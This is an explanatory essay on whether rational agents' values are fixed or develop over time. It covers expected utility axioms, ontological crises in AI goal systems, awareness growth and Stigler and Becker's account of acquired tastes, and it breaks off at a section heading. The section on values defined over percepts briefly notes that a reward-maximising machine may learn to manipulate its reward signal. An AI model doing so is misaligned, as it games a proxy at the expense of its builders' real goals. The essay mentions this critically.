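# How agents come to have their values, and whether models with fixed values can describe them

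## The fixed-value model and the developmental alternative

In decision theory, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually an individual person. An agent has beliefs about how the world is and makes choices guided by its values, which are the things it cares about. In the standard theory of rational choice, the fixed-value model, an agent's beliefs change as evidence comes in, but its values are taken as given and nothing it learns alters them.

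Nobody thinks the fixed-value model is literally true of people, who change careers, tastes and convictions all their lives. Even so, decision theorists have become more willing to account for such changes only in recent years, according to *Preference Change* (2024), a short introductory book on the subject. Proponents of developmental accounts, which some of them prefer to call "generative", go further. They hold that values arise and change through the same processes that make something an agent in the first place, so a theory of agents that starts from finished values leaves out part of what it should explain. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the fixed-value model assumes, which is less than people often suppose.

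### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

An agent has a preference between two options when it finds one more desirable than the other or is indifferent between them. If an agent can rank every pair in a finite set of options, and the rankings never run in a circle, then one can assign each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. This assignment is called a utility function, usually written u. So far the numbers show only the order of the options. The scores 3, 2 and 1 give the same ranking as 1,000, 2 and 1, so averaging them makes no sense.

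Averages of utility matter because most choices have uncertain outcomes. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, gave meaning to the gaps between utilities by using lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose a woman likes tea best, coffee less, and going without least of all. We set u(tea) = 1 and u(nothing) = 0. We then offer her either a sure cup of coffee or a lottery that yields tea with probability p and otherwise nothing, and raise p until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at p = 0.6, then u(coffee) = 0.6. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but once we fix them, her attitude to the lottery determines the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) applies the same procedure to holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and warns that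 the numbers don't measure how good an option is in absolute terms or how one person's liking compares with another's.

The expected utility of a lottery L is the utility of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and summed:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

The coffee measurement took for granted that she judges lotteries by this sum. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences would justify the assumption. They laid down four axioms:

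- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, the agent finds some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, that ranking survives when each of them is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

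They then proved that an agent's preferences obey all four axioms exactly when the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. The function is unique apart from its zero and its unit, so au + b (with a positive) represents the same preferences as u. As Levine (2026) carefully puts it in *Math for AI Safety*, such an agent behaves *as if* it were maximising the expectation of a utility function.

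People dispute the axioms. Defenders of transitivity point out that someone with circular preferences will pay to trade A for B, B for C and C for A, ending up with what they started with and less money. Independence is harder to defend. The economist Maurice Allais found that many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, yet also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The two choices differ only in what both options pay in the other 66% of cases, which is $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second, so independence rules out this combination of preferences.

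None of this bears directly on whether values change. A person could keep Allais's preferences for life, or could satisfy all four axioms with one utility function on Monday and another on Friday. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns a single preference relation, and their proof does not support the further assumption that this relation stays the same over time.

It also leaves open where the preferences came from and how a mind realises them. As Dietrich and List (2013) observe in *Where do preferences come from?*, rational choice theorists usually take preferences as fixed from outside the theory and say little about their origin. A mathematician can write down u for any agent who obeys the axioms, but the proof does not show that u exists anywhere inside the agent. According to *Values*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, most things one might count as agents will have no genuine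 utility function, and even a preference ordering need not exist inside the system that acts on it.

### News and acquired tastes

The woman who likes tea has time to visit one of two shops. The left-hand shop sells only tea and sometimes runs out, while the right-hand shop sells only coffee and never does. In Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries the probabilities are given, but here she must supply her own, a case Leonard Savage covered with a further theorem in 1954. Suppose she thinks the tea shop has tea with probability 0.9. Going left then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and going right has 0.6, so she goes left.

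Before she sets out, a friend mentions that he saw no tea on the shelf. He would say this one time in twenty if there were tea, and nine times in ten if there were none. By Bayes's rule, her probability of finding tea drops to (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9), which is one third. Going left is now worth about 0.33, so she turns right. Her choice and her preference between the two walks have reversed, but her utilities for tea, coffee and nothing have not changed.

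The fixed-value model handles this kind of change very well, and its defenders hope to handle every other kind the same way. According to *A model of non-informational preference change*, also by Dietrich and List, the standard view in political science and economics is that fundamental preferences are fixed and any shift in preference between options comes from learning information.

Suppose instead that the woman spends a year in an office with a coffee machine and no kettle. At first she drinks the coffee without enthusiasm, but she gradually comes to like it, and by the end of the year she chooses coffee over tea when both are free and within reach. A change in probabilities can't explain this choice, because she is certain to get whichever drink she reaches for. If tea and nothing keep their old scores of 1 and 0, coffee now scores above 1. When the outcomes are described as "tea", "coffee"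 and "nothing", only a change in u can explain her new preference.

Dietrich and List model this by treating each option as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which affect the agent's preferences at a given time. She could have described the smell of coffee accurately on her first day, but it came to matter to her during the year, and her ranking of the drinks changed with it. One can still object that she wanted a pleasant drink from the start and merely found out that coffee is one. This objection saves the fixed-value model by replacing a fixed value for particular drinks with a more basic one for pleasure, but it then needs an independent reason to believe that she has the more basic value.

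### A summary of choices or a cause of them

What changed in her when u changed depends on what a utility function is. On the summary reading, which philosophers of economics call behaviourism, u is a compact description of choices. Giving coffee a score of 0.6 reports what she picks, or would pick, from various menus and lotteries. On the cause reading, called mentalism, u describes a state of the woman herself, some liking or wanting that combines with her beliefs to produce the choices. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) defends mentalism and compares preferences to electrons, which exist even though nobody observes them directly. Suppose we say that Franz leaves his office for a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes the café has some. A mentalist takes this explanation to name two real states of Franz, while a behaviourist takes it as a convenient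 redescription of his walk.

Philosophers mostly read utility as a cause of behaviour (the mentalist reading), and economists mostly read it as a summary of behaviour (the behaviourist reading). Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, thinks the mentalist reading suits describing how people decide, while the behaviourist reading is needed for advising them on how they ought to decide. But Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even those who want psychological explanations should give the preferences in their models a behavioural reading.

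How we interpret preferences also affects the axioms. Completeness is a strong requirement if preferences are judgments, but it holds automatically if they are just summaries of choices, because a person facing two options always ends up doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty, options that many thoughtful people have no ranking for. We would expect such gaps in an agent whose values are still forming, but they never appear if preferences only summarize choices.

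In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* (2023), a written dialogue with Mateusz Bagiński that both label as partly speculative, Nora Ammann complains that people switch from one reading to the other without noticing. For example, an observer watches someone choose tea and infers a utility function in which tea scores high. Later, when someone asks why she chose tea, the observer cites the function. Ammann caricatures this explanation as "the agent did X because they have an X-shaped value". But the value was inferred from the choices, so using it to explain them adds nothing. Worse, she thinks, the habit convinces people that values are discrete objects with definite properties, when researchers may be too confused about values to assume that the word refers to any single thing.

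The circle can be broken with further evidence. If a function inferred from the woman's weekday choices also predicts her weekend choices, what she says when asked, and how far she will walk in the rain, then the hypothesis that a lasting state lies behind her choices has some support. Dietrich and List recommend roughly this approach, since they want economists to accept verbal reports and physiological evidence alongside choices. They stop short of identifying preferences with brain processes, and *The futile search for true utility* (2013) also warns economists against relying on the claim that particular neural areas literally compute utility. Choices alone are rarely enough because, as Levine points out, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. A stranger who sees the woman turn right cannot tell whether she loves coffee or has heard that the tea is gone.

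Ammann's complaint does not refute the cause reading, but it does explain part of the appeal of fixed values. A function that summarises last year's choices need not describe next year's. Once people picture that function as an object inside the agent, though, it is natural to suppose that it stays the same while the agent's beliefs change.

### Does the model fail only while an agent is growing up?

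In the dialogue, Ammann objects that expected utility theory gives a static picture of agents, whereas she wants to know how they work and how they come to be. She distinguishes two versions of this objection. The weak thesis is that the theory does not apply while an agent is growing up, but describes it adequately once it has become a "proper" agent. The strong thesis, which she defends, is that the theory is inadequate throughout the agent's life, for the same reasons in adulthood as in childhood.

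She gives two reasons. First, agents at every age keep encountering kinds of things they had no concept of and so had formed no attitude towards. Second, whatever process turns something into an agent continues for as long as the agent exists.

It is less clear how much these reasons establish. Ammann qualifies the first by granting that an agent may at some point reach a set of concepts that it never revises again before it dies, because they suffice for everything it happens to meet. She treats it as a hard empirical question how often people past 25, 50, or 75 still face such revisions, and whether the rate was lower in the eighteenth century than it is now, but she bets that the revisions are frequent. The second reason is closer to a restatement of the thesis than to evidence for it, and she says she mostly does not know what the process is. She does name pressures that constrain it: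 what anything must do to persist at all, natural selection, and, for agents capable of reasoning, the demands of rational coherence. Ammann accepts that the last of these, which expected utility theory captures, is a real pressure, but denies that it is the only one.

Occasional changes in adults' values also would not make the model inadequate all the time. Treating the woman's utilities as constant is harmless over the ten minutes in which she decides between two shops, even if the year in the office will change them. A defender of the weak thesis could concede such changes and still hold that the model works between them. For the strong thesis, Ammann needs changes so frequent, or so bound up with ordinary learning, that no stretch of adult life is free of them. She believes something like this, since she suspects that every change of belief is also, to some degree, a change of value,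 usually one too small to show in behaviour.

Bagiński defends expected utility differently, by comparing it with Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how a rational agent should set and revise its probabilities. That theory describes reasoners who know every logical truth and never contradict themselves. Philosophers have standard replies to the objection that no such reasoner exists. One is that the theory states an ideal, and a person can improve by coming closer to it even though nobody reaches it. Another is that the theory resembles the ideal gas model in physics, which is wrong in detail about every real gas but roughly right about many, and can be corrected by adding back what it left out. Bagiński suggests that expected utility might be useful as either an ideal or an approximation.

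The comparison with an ideal gas is the better defence, and it may concede most of Ammann's point. Correcting the model for an agent whose tastes shift means adding a rule for how u changes with experience, and that rule would be a developmental account, or the core of one. The remaining disagreement would be whether the rule is a correction to the theory of agents or the main part of it. Treating expected utility as an ideal helps less here. The woman can use it to decide how to act on her liking for tea and coffee. If someone hands her a drink unlike anything she has tasted, she can't use it to work out what to make of the drink, beyond keeping her preferences consistent.

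Bagiński also concedes a point that weakens his own side. The question of where values come from seems to raise the same difficulty Bayesians have long had with priors, the probabilities an agent starts with before it has any evidence. He suggests that both puzzles may arise because theorists imagine a finished agent and then place it in the world, whereas real agents develop gradually out of the world. Ammann readily agrees. She distinguishes this issue from goal preservation, the question of whether an agent that could freeze its values would want to, since in her view real agents cannot freeze theirs.

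### What counts as a change of value

Both theses require a way to recognise a change of value. Ammann distinguishes three kinds. In value replacement, a new value replaces an old one on the same matter. For example, Anna used to eat meat without qualms, but came to think that animals matter morally and turned vegetarian. In value development, an agent gains a value without losing any, as when Bob, who has always prized courage, comes to prize compassion as well. In value refinement, an existing value becomes more specific. Clara used to think honesty meant not saying false things, but now she also thinks it dishonest to mislead someone with a carefully chosen truth.

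Anna's utility function now ranks two outcomes in the opposite order, and Bob's gives weight to a feature of outcomes that used to have none. Clara's splits one outcome into two. "Clara says something true" used to have a single score, but now it has a lower score when she intends the true statement to deceive.

People can behave differently without changing their values. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint still values the money, and Ammann sets such cases aside as pretended changes. She adds a stricter condition, that the change could have gone another way. Clara might have refined honesty differently, by deciding that white lies are acceptable, or by coming to care whether people tell the truth gladly or only out of duty. If her later view was bound to emerge, Ammann allows that one could describe it as the unfolding of a latent value, which Clara already had before she could notice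 it or act on it. On that description, her values have not really changed.

Ammann says only that the alternative must have been open "in the relevant sense". If that meant open given everything that ever happened to Clara, a determinist would have to say that nobody's values ever change. The sensible reading is that Clara, starting with the same values, could have come to hold different ones if she had had different experiences or thought differently about the same ones.

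Even on that reading, the condition gives an awkward result for nearly universal changes. Suppose puberty brings an interest in sex and romance regardless of upbringing. Ammann's test implies that the interest was latent at eight, so no value has changed. Yet any utility function that fits the child's choices at eight will fit the same person's choices at eighteen badly. Someone who reads utility as a summary of choices has to call this a change. To deny it, one must read utility as a cause of choices and add that the cause was present in the child before it affected any of the child's choices.

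## Values for things an agent has never conceived of

It is easy to believe in a latent value when nearly everyone comes to have it, as with an interest in romance. It is harder when the value concerns something the agent could not have represented at all. Ammann rests her main case for changing values on such things. Her argument, which she calls the argument from open-endedness, has four steps:

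1. Real agents are bounded. Their memory, attention and time are limited, so none of them starts with a complete ontology, which is the set of concepts in which an agent represents the world.
2. They therefore keep meeting kinds of thing that their ontology left out.
3. Because they have never considered these things, they have no stance towards them, for or against.
4. To get by they have to form a stance, and forming one changes their values.

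If every step holds, learning about the world sometimes changes what an agent values.

Few people would deny that agents are bounded, but a bounded agent can still have a complete ontology. A child who plays noughts and crosses, for example, can represent every position in the game. For an ontology to be incomplete, the world has to be large relative to the agent, as it plainly is for people. It also matters whether we count something as new when the agent has the concept but has never considered it. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, notes that she could not ask herself whether to play jai alai, a Basque ball game, if she lacked the concept, but that she can easily fail to ask even though she has it. Someone who has the concept but has never asked may already have had an attitude towards playing.

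An agent can also judge something it had never conceived of by the values it already has. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) tells the story of a governor in British India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. Local people began to breed the snakes for the money, many escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. The governor had not conceived of cobra breeding, but he needed no new value to deplore it, because he already wanted fewer cobras. He did have to revise his beliefs about causes, which is what the paper models.

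The remaining claim is that forming a stance changes the agent's values. Ammann expects the reply that the agent held the value latently. She answers that if this were true of every value, an agent's model of the world would already have to contain everything it will ever evaluate, and no bounded agent has such a model. But a general liking can cover things the agent has no concept of. A woman who liked sweet things was disposed to like saccharin before any chemist made it. So Ammann needs cases in which an agent's old values, together with full information about the new thing, are compatible with more than one stance.

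### When an agent's concepts stop applying

Programmers meet the problem when they give a goal to a machine that can improve its own model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines a machine that knows classical physics, understands temperature as the movement of atoms, and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Then it adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model. Its utility function now refers to things that its world does not contain. This is an ontological crisis, a change of ontology that leaves an agent's old values without a clear meaning. Until the machine resolves the crisis, it can't plan, because it has no way to score the outcomes of its actions.

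De Blanc's proposal is to translate the old utility function into the new ontology. Call the old set of states O₀ and the new set O₁. The agent has a utility U(x) for each old state x. De Blanc looks for a map φ that matches each new state y with the old states it corresponds to. The match can be spread over several old states, so φ(x|y) is a probability. The new state then gets the average of the old utilities, weighted by the match:

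U′(y) = Σ φ(x|y) U(x), summed over the old states x

To find φ, he also introduces a second map, from the old states to the new ones, and compares the two models' predictions. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating the prediction back should give something close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the models should agree about what the agent's sensors will show. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and picks the pair of maps that makes the total smallest.

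De Blanc tried this on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. His program started with random maps and gradually improved them. The best of ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, the second location with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle location almost evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore scores 1 and everywhere else scores 0, as one would hope.

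The procedure looks less good if the agent had wanted to be as far right as possible and had scored the four locations 0, 1, 2 and 3. The same map gives the five locations scores of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The two middle steps are now worth half as much as the steps at either end, although nothing in the old goal picked out the middle. An agent that cared about its distance from the left wall would score the five locations 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, while one that cared what fraction of the corridor lay behind it would score them 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. In the four-location corridor these were the same goal. De Blanc's criterion can't determine which of them the agent "really" had, because it uses only the two models' predictions, not U.

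Other features of the procedure are arbitrary too. The program found several local optima, meaning maps that no small change would improve, so the answer can depend on where the search begins. Each new score is an average of old ones, so an agent that translates its values this way can never rate a new outcome above the best one it had already conceived or below the worst. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large ontologies. He meant to start a discussion of the problem, and he suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their understanding of the world changes.

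### One survivor or two

A much smaller change of ontology can produce the gap that Ammann needs. A climber is stuck on a mountain, and a rescuer can think of only two outcomes. Either the climber survives, which she scores 1, or the climber dies, which she scores 0. She then learns that a machine can duplicate people, so there could also be two living copies of the climber. She now has to decide how to score an outcome she had never conceived of.

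Two copies of the climber score 1 if she cares only that he lives, and 2 if she counts each living person. Both scores preserve all her earlier preferences, since she still prefers his survival to his death and ranks every lottery between the two as she did before.

The answers nevertheless lead her to act differently. Suppose she can choose between a safe rescue that certainly saves the climber and a risky one that yields two copies with probability 0.6 and otherwise no survivor. If two copies score 1, the risky rescue is worth 0.6 and she should choose the safe one. If they score 2, it is worth 1.2 and she should take the risk. Scores of 0.5 or −1 would fit her old preferences equally well, and might appeal to her if she finds duplication repugnant. De Blanc's averaging would exclude 2 from the start because no old outcome scored above 1, but that limit comes from the procedure rather than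 from her values.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries can measure the missing number only if she already has an attitude about how much two copies matter. If she is indifferent between the two rescues when the risky one works with probability p, then two copies score 1/p. But until today, "the climber lives" and "as many people live as possible" agreed in every case she could conceive, so she had no occasion to prefer one to the other.

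A real rescuer has other values that bear on the question. She would probably rather save two strangers than one, which supports a score of 2. She may also think that a second copy of a manuscript adds little once the first is safe, which supports 1. Either comparison could persuade her, but her ranking of strangers and manuscripts doesn't determine which one to follow. A meta-value, a value about what values to have or how to revise them, would help if she had one that covered the case.

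A defender of fixed values can object that the agent has only completed her utility function, not changed it, since her old scores stayed the same. By Ammann's definitions, this still counts as value development, because she could have settled on a different score for the new outcome. The disagreement is partly about what counts as "change". Either way, the fixed-value model takes the utility function as an input, and here that input has no score for an outcome she must now make a choice about.

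### Growing awareness

Decision theorists have studied a related problem about belief, called awareness growth, in which an agent comes to consider a possibility it had not represented before. Ordinary Bayesian learning cannot represent this, because evidence can rule possibilities out or change their probabilities, but it cannot add new ones. Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed a rule for such cases in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2013.

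They define a state as a full specification of what each available act would lead to. With two acts and two possible consequences there are four states, and the discovery of a third consequence raises the number to nine. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery, and add two conditions to connect her earlier and later preferences. She must rank lotteries over the old consequences as she did before. And when two acts differ only in what they yield in the old states, she must rank them as before as well. They prove that her probabilities then keep their old proportions. If s and t are old states that she thought possible, P is her old probability and P⁺ her new one,

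P⁺(s) / P⁺(t) = P(s) / P(t)

One of their examples of awareness growth is the voyage of Columbus, who could not have counted a new continent among the possible results. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that he gives probability 0.6 to reaching India, 0.3 to turning back and 0.1 to shipwreck. Then it occurs to him that an unknown continent might be in the way, and he gives that 0.5. The other three probabilities shrink to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, keeping their ratio of six to three to one. Ordinary updating takes the probability of an eliminated possibility and divides it proportionally among the others. Here probability moves the other way, from the existing possibilities to the new one, hence "reverse".

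The theorem doesn't fix the 0.5. Karni and Vierø do not see this as a serious defect, because standard Bayesian theory also leaves an agent's initial probabilities open. The theorem also doesn't fix how much Columbus should value a new continent. His later utility function must agree with the earlier one on the old consequences, apart from the choice of zero and unit, but is otherwise free. The rescuer has the same freedom, since a score of either 1 or 2 for two copies satisfies the theorem.

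Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that even for beliefs, the rule is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their counterexamples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Another friend then points out a possibility he had never considered, that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He now thinks an affair is less likely relative to warm friendship. It is reasonable for him to change his mind in this way, even though it changes the ratio of two old probabilities.

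The philosopher Anna Mahtani published further counterexamples in 2021, and Columbus's voyage provides a similar one. Before he thinks of a new continent, "he reaches land" and "he reaches India" describe the same outcome for him, and he assigns it probability 0.6 and "he never lands" 0.4. Afterwards, reaching land includes reaching the continent, so it must be more probable than reaching India. He can keep the old three-to-two ratio to "he never lands" for either reaching land or reaching India, but not for both.

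Steele and Stefánsson grant that the rule may be sound within the restricted models for which its defenders proposed it. They think the failures occur because a new possibility can change how an agent understands the old ones, so there is no clear line between the beliefs that a discovery affects and those it doesn't. Others have tried to repair or extend the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates revising what an agent considers possible from extending her beliefs to the new possibilities, and argues that Mahtani's cases show the need for a theory of the first before anyone proposes a rule for the second. In a preliminary note, Schipper (2025) shows that an agent who slightly doubts her own probabilities may seem to break the rule, because becoming aware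 of something new can lead her to replace them with a different set.

The rescuer and Columbus both face a case where two descriptions that used to coincide no longer do, but the rescuer is in a worse position. Probabilities must sum to one, so Columbus has to take whatever probability he gives the new continent from something else. Utility has no fixed total, so the rescuer can give two copies any score without changing her other scores. Columbus can also sail west and find out, whereas no number of observed duplications would show the rescuer that 2 was the right score and 1 a mistake. Living among duplicates might well change her mind, but the two sides dispute whether that would correct an error or continue to form the value.

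For values, the closest counterpart to keeping the old probability ratios is keeping the old preferences, which Karni and Vierø already assume. One could not ask for more than this, and sometimes even this is too much, because it makes sense only if the agent can still recognise the old outcomes after the discovery. De Blanc's machine, for example, can no longer find any atoms, and its old preferences don't specify which of its new states they apply to.

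### A score for "something else"

Perhaps an agent can prepare for surprises by including "something else" among the outcomes from the beginning. Philosophers call this a catch-all. It makes the agent's list of outcomes complete, if vague, so nothing that happens will fall outside it. Karni and Vierø (2016) developed a formal version, in which an agent expects that she may discover consequences she can't yet imagine, and assigns a utility to them although they may not exist.

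Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all makes sense from the agent's point of view. "Something else" means everything outside the possibilities she can describe, and she would apparently need some idea of the whole range of possibilities to grasp that. They admit that this worry may rule out too much, since people have opinions about plenty of things they can't specify precisely. They claim more cautiously that an agent may use a catch-all, but that nobody has shown that rationality requires it.

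Even a perfectly clear catch-all would help mainly before the discovery. If Columbus scores India at 1, shipwreck at 0 and "something else" at 0.5, he can decide whether a voyage into the unknown is worth the risk. Now suppose "something else" turns out to cover two equally likely things, a new continent and a new disease. If he insists that their average stay at 0.5, he can score the continent 0.9 and the disease 0.1, or the other way round. He will prefer the continent, but not because of the 0.5. For the rescuer, an earlier score for "something else" would be even less help in deciding whether a second copy of a man adds anything to the first. The catch-all makes the agent's ontology complete in the thin sense that it covers every outcome, but it leaves open how she should value each particular thing when she meets it.

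### Values that no discovery could unsettle

Another reply is to define the utility function on something that stays the same whatever the agent learns, most obviously its experiences. Physicists have revised their account of what a burn is several times, but burns still hurt just as much. An agent that cared only about how its life felt could adopt any ontology without having to translate its goals.

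De Blanc considers a version of this for machines, in which utility is defined over percepts, the inputs that reach a machine through its sensors. The possible sequences of percepts stay the same when the machine's theory of the outside world changes. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined mathematically, has a utility function of this kind, since it always tries to maximise the signal on a reward channel. De Blanc accepts that this avoids the crisis, but finds it unsatisfactory. The builder wants the machine to bring about something in the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the machine may learn to manipulate.

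The rescuer could make a similar complaint. She wants the climber to live, but if her utility function covered only her own experiences, a convincing hallucination of the rescue would be as good to her as the rescue itself. So the reply keeps values fixed by attributing to her a value she would deny having. It can be correct only if she is wrong about what she cares about, which is what people who think that pleasure underlies all other values believe.

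Experiences are also less stable than the reply requires. De Blanc's procedure assumes a fixed set of sensor readings, and he lists the replacement of an agent's sensors among the problems he leaves open. If the machine copies the rescuer herself, "my future experiences" no longer refers to a single stream, and she has to decide whether to care about one copy's experiences, both copies' experiences, or the better of the two. If she instead cared about all experiences, whoever has them, she would face a new form of the climber's case, because she would have to decide whether two identical experiences count once or twice.

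### How often it happens

The hypothetical case of the duplicated climber shows that old values can fail to settle a new one, but not that this happens often. Many changes of ontology have little effect on an agent's values. Physicists who accept quantum mechanics still heat their houses to a comfortable temperature, because they never valued the warmth as a movement of atoms. Europeans who encountered syphilis, another of Karni and Vierø's examples of awareness growth, could judge it bad by the values they already had. At the other extreme, someone who loses a religious faith may find that many of her aims no longer make sense. Reliable contraception probably falls in between. It raised questions about sex and marriage that people had not needed to answer while sex and pregnancy were hard to separate, and they answered them in different ways. Counting new concepts would therefore greatly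 overstate the number of new values.

Ammann's guess that such crises are frequent rests on casual observation. In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, she admits that the calm of most adult lives could mean either that crises are rare or that people are surprisingly good at resolving them. She also wonders whether agents who faced them often would try to avoid having to revise their concepts, and what that effort would look like. Studies of how people respond when a familiar distinction no longer applies might help to separate these possibilities, especially if people with similar earlier values settled the same new question differently. Even then, the difference might come from earlier values that nobody had measured.

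How many changes in values there are also depends on what we count as valuing. Aronowitz imagines Masha, a committed atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, where someone else might ask whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz argues that part of what a person values lies in how she divides up the possibilities, so Masha still values something of her former life. Aronowitz makes this claim only for agents with limited computing power, who have to simplify the world before they can choose. If she is right, an agent who learns to draw a new distinction may change her values slightly without any crisis, and such changes must be very common. But we could also describe Masha's question as a leftover habit of attention, which affects what she has for lunch but isn't part of what she cares about.

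## Whether fixed values lie beneath the changing ones

Someone who believes in fixed values can admit that Masha's lunches have changed, or that a convert's whole way of life has, and still hold that the values explaining these changes stayed the same. The agent may have valued the thing that changed only as a means to something else, she may have held the new value latently all along, or a meta-value that never changes may have governed the process. These defences need different evidence, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

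### Chocolates and poems

Ammann sets out the first defence before arguing against it. In the example, a man likes chocolates and believes there are some in a yellow box, so he values having the box at hand. When he learns that the box is empty, he loses interest in it. His value for the box was instrumental, because he wanted it only as a means of getting chocolate. He values chocolate for its own sake, which makes it a terminal value, and learning that the box is empty does not change that.

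Nobody disputes this case, which works like the news about the tea shop. In Ammann's other, harder example, Garry sets out to become someone who loves poetry and eventually succeeds. A defender of fixed values can treat him like the woman who came to like coffee. On this view, he wanted pleasure from the beginning, and poetry plays the same role as the yellow box.

If someone refills the box and tells the man so, he wants it again at once, but nobody could have made Garry love poetry by telling him that poems give pleasure. He may well have believed that on the first day, and it may be why he began. But he couldn't yet get the pleasure himself, and no information would have changed that. To keep Garry's values fixed, the defender must say that something other than his beliefs changed.

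### Skill as the thing that changes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that the missing factor is skill. The title is a proverb meaning that there is no disputing about tastes, which they reinterpreted to mean that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They argued that economists should therefore explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes, and never by a change of taste.

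Acquired tastes look like an obvious counterexample. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that people don't get utility directly from the goods they buy or the hours they spend. They use goods, time and skill to produce what they really want, which in this case is "music appreciation". Write M for the amount of appreciation and Z for everything else a person produces and enjoys. The model then has three parts:

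U = U(M, Z)

M = M(t, S)

Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ)

The first line is the utility function, which never changes. In the second, appreciation depends on t, the time spent listening, and S, the listener's stock of musical skill. More of either produces more appreciation, and greater skill also makes each extra hour more productive. In the third, her skill in period j depends on how much appreciation she produced in earlier periods and on her education, E.

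Some invented numbers show how this imitates a change of taste. A woman has ten free hours a week. Suppose that M = S × t, that Z is the number of hours she spends on other things, and that U = √M + √Z. She does best by listening for 10S/(1 + S) hours, which gives the following results as her skill grows:

| Skill (S) | Hours of listening | Appreciation (M) | Hours needed per unit of appreciation |
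|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 0.25 |

The formula for U is the same in every row, though a friend who watched her go from two hours of music a week to eight would say that she had acquired a taste for it. Only the time each unit of appreciation takes has changed, from four hours to a quarter of an hour. Stigler and Becker call this time a shadow price because it isn't charged in a market.

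In their full model, the listener also looks ahead. The shadow price is w/MP − A, where w is her hourly wage, MP is the extra appreciation that another hour produces, and A is the value of the time she will save later because listening now improves her skill. A young listener has many years to use that skill, so she has a reason to listen even while she gets little out of it. This fits Garry's first months with poetry rather well.

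They treat heroin the same way, except that the effect of experience is reversed. The user produces "euphoria", and each use reduces the stock of "euphoric capital", so the same euphoria takes more heroin next time. If the user cuts back only a little on euphoria as it gets more expensive, heroin use rises while euphoria falls. In their similar account of fashion, people have always wanted social distinction, but the clothes that provide it keep changing.

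The model also has implications that do not follow from simply saying that tastes change. Practice increases the time spent listening only if demand for appreciation responds strongly to its price. A listener who wanted a fixed amount of appreciation each week would need fewer hours as she improved. Stigler and Becker also predict that a tax will reduce the use of beneficially addictive goods, such as music, much more than the use of harmful ones. They expect older people to adapt less than the young to a permanent change in their surroundings, even if both have the same tastes, because older people's skills suit the old surroundings and they have fewer years left to benefit from new skills.

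It is less clear whether the model shows that values are fixed. We can write the woman's utility in terms of hours instead of appreciation, as √S × √t + √(10 − t). The weight on music is then √S, which rises from 0.5 to 2 as she gains experience. Her utility function therefore changes if we describe the outcomes as hours of music but not if we describe them as units of appreciation, even though both descriptions imply the same choices.

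To decide between these descriptions, we would have to measure skill separately. If "skill" just means whatever makes listening more rewarding, S is only another name for the change of taste. A psychologist could test whether the woman recognises a theme when it returns in another key. If people's listening rose and fell with their scores on such tests, that would support Stigler and Becker's explanation. A retired critic who scores as well as ever but no longer cares for opera would count against it, unless some other price had changed for her.

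Heroin acts directly on the brain, so if preferences are real states of a person, as mentalists believe, the drug may well change some of them along with the cost of euphoria. Stigler and Becker's model could then correctly predict what an addict buys but misdescribe what the drug did to the addict.

### A utility function that fits anything

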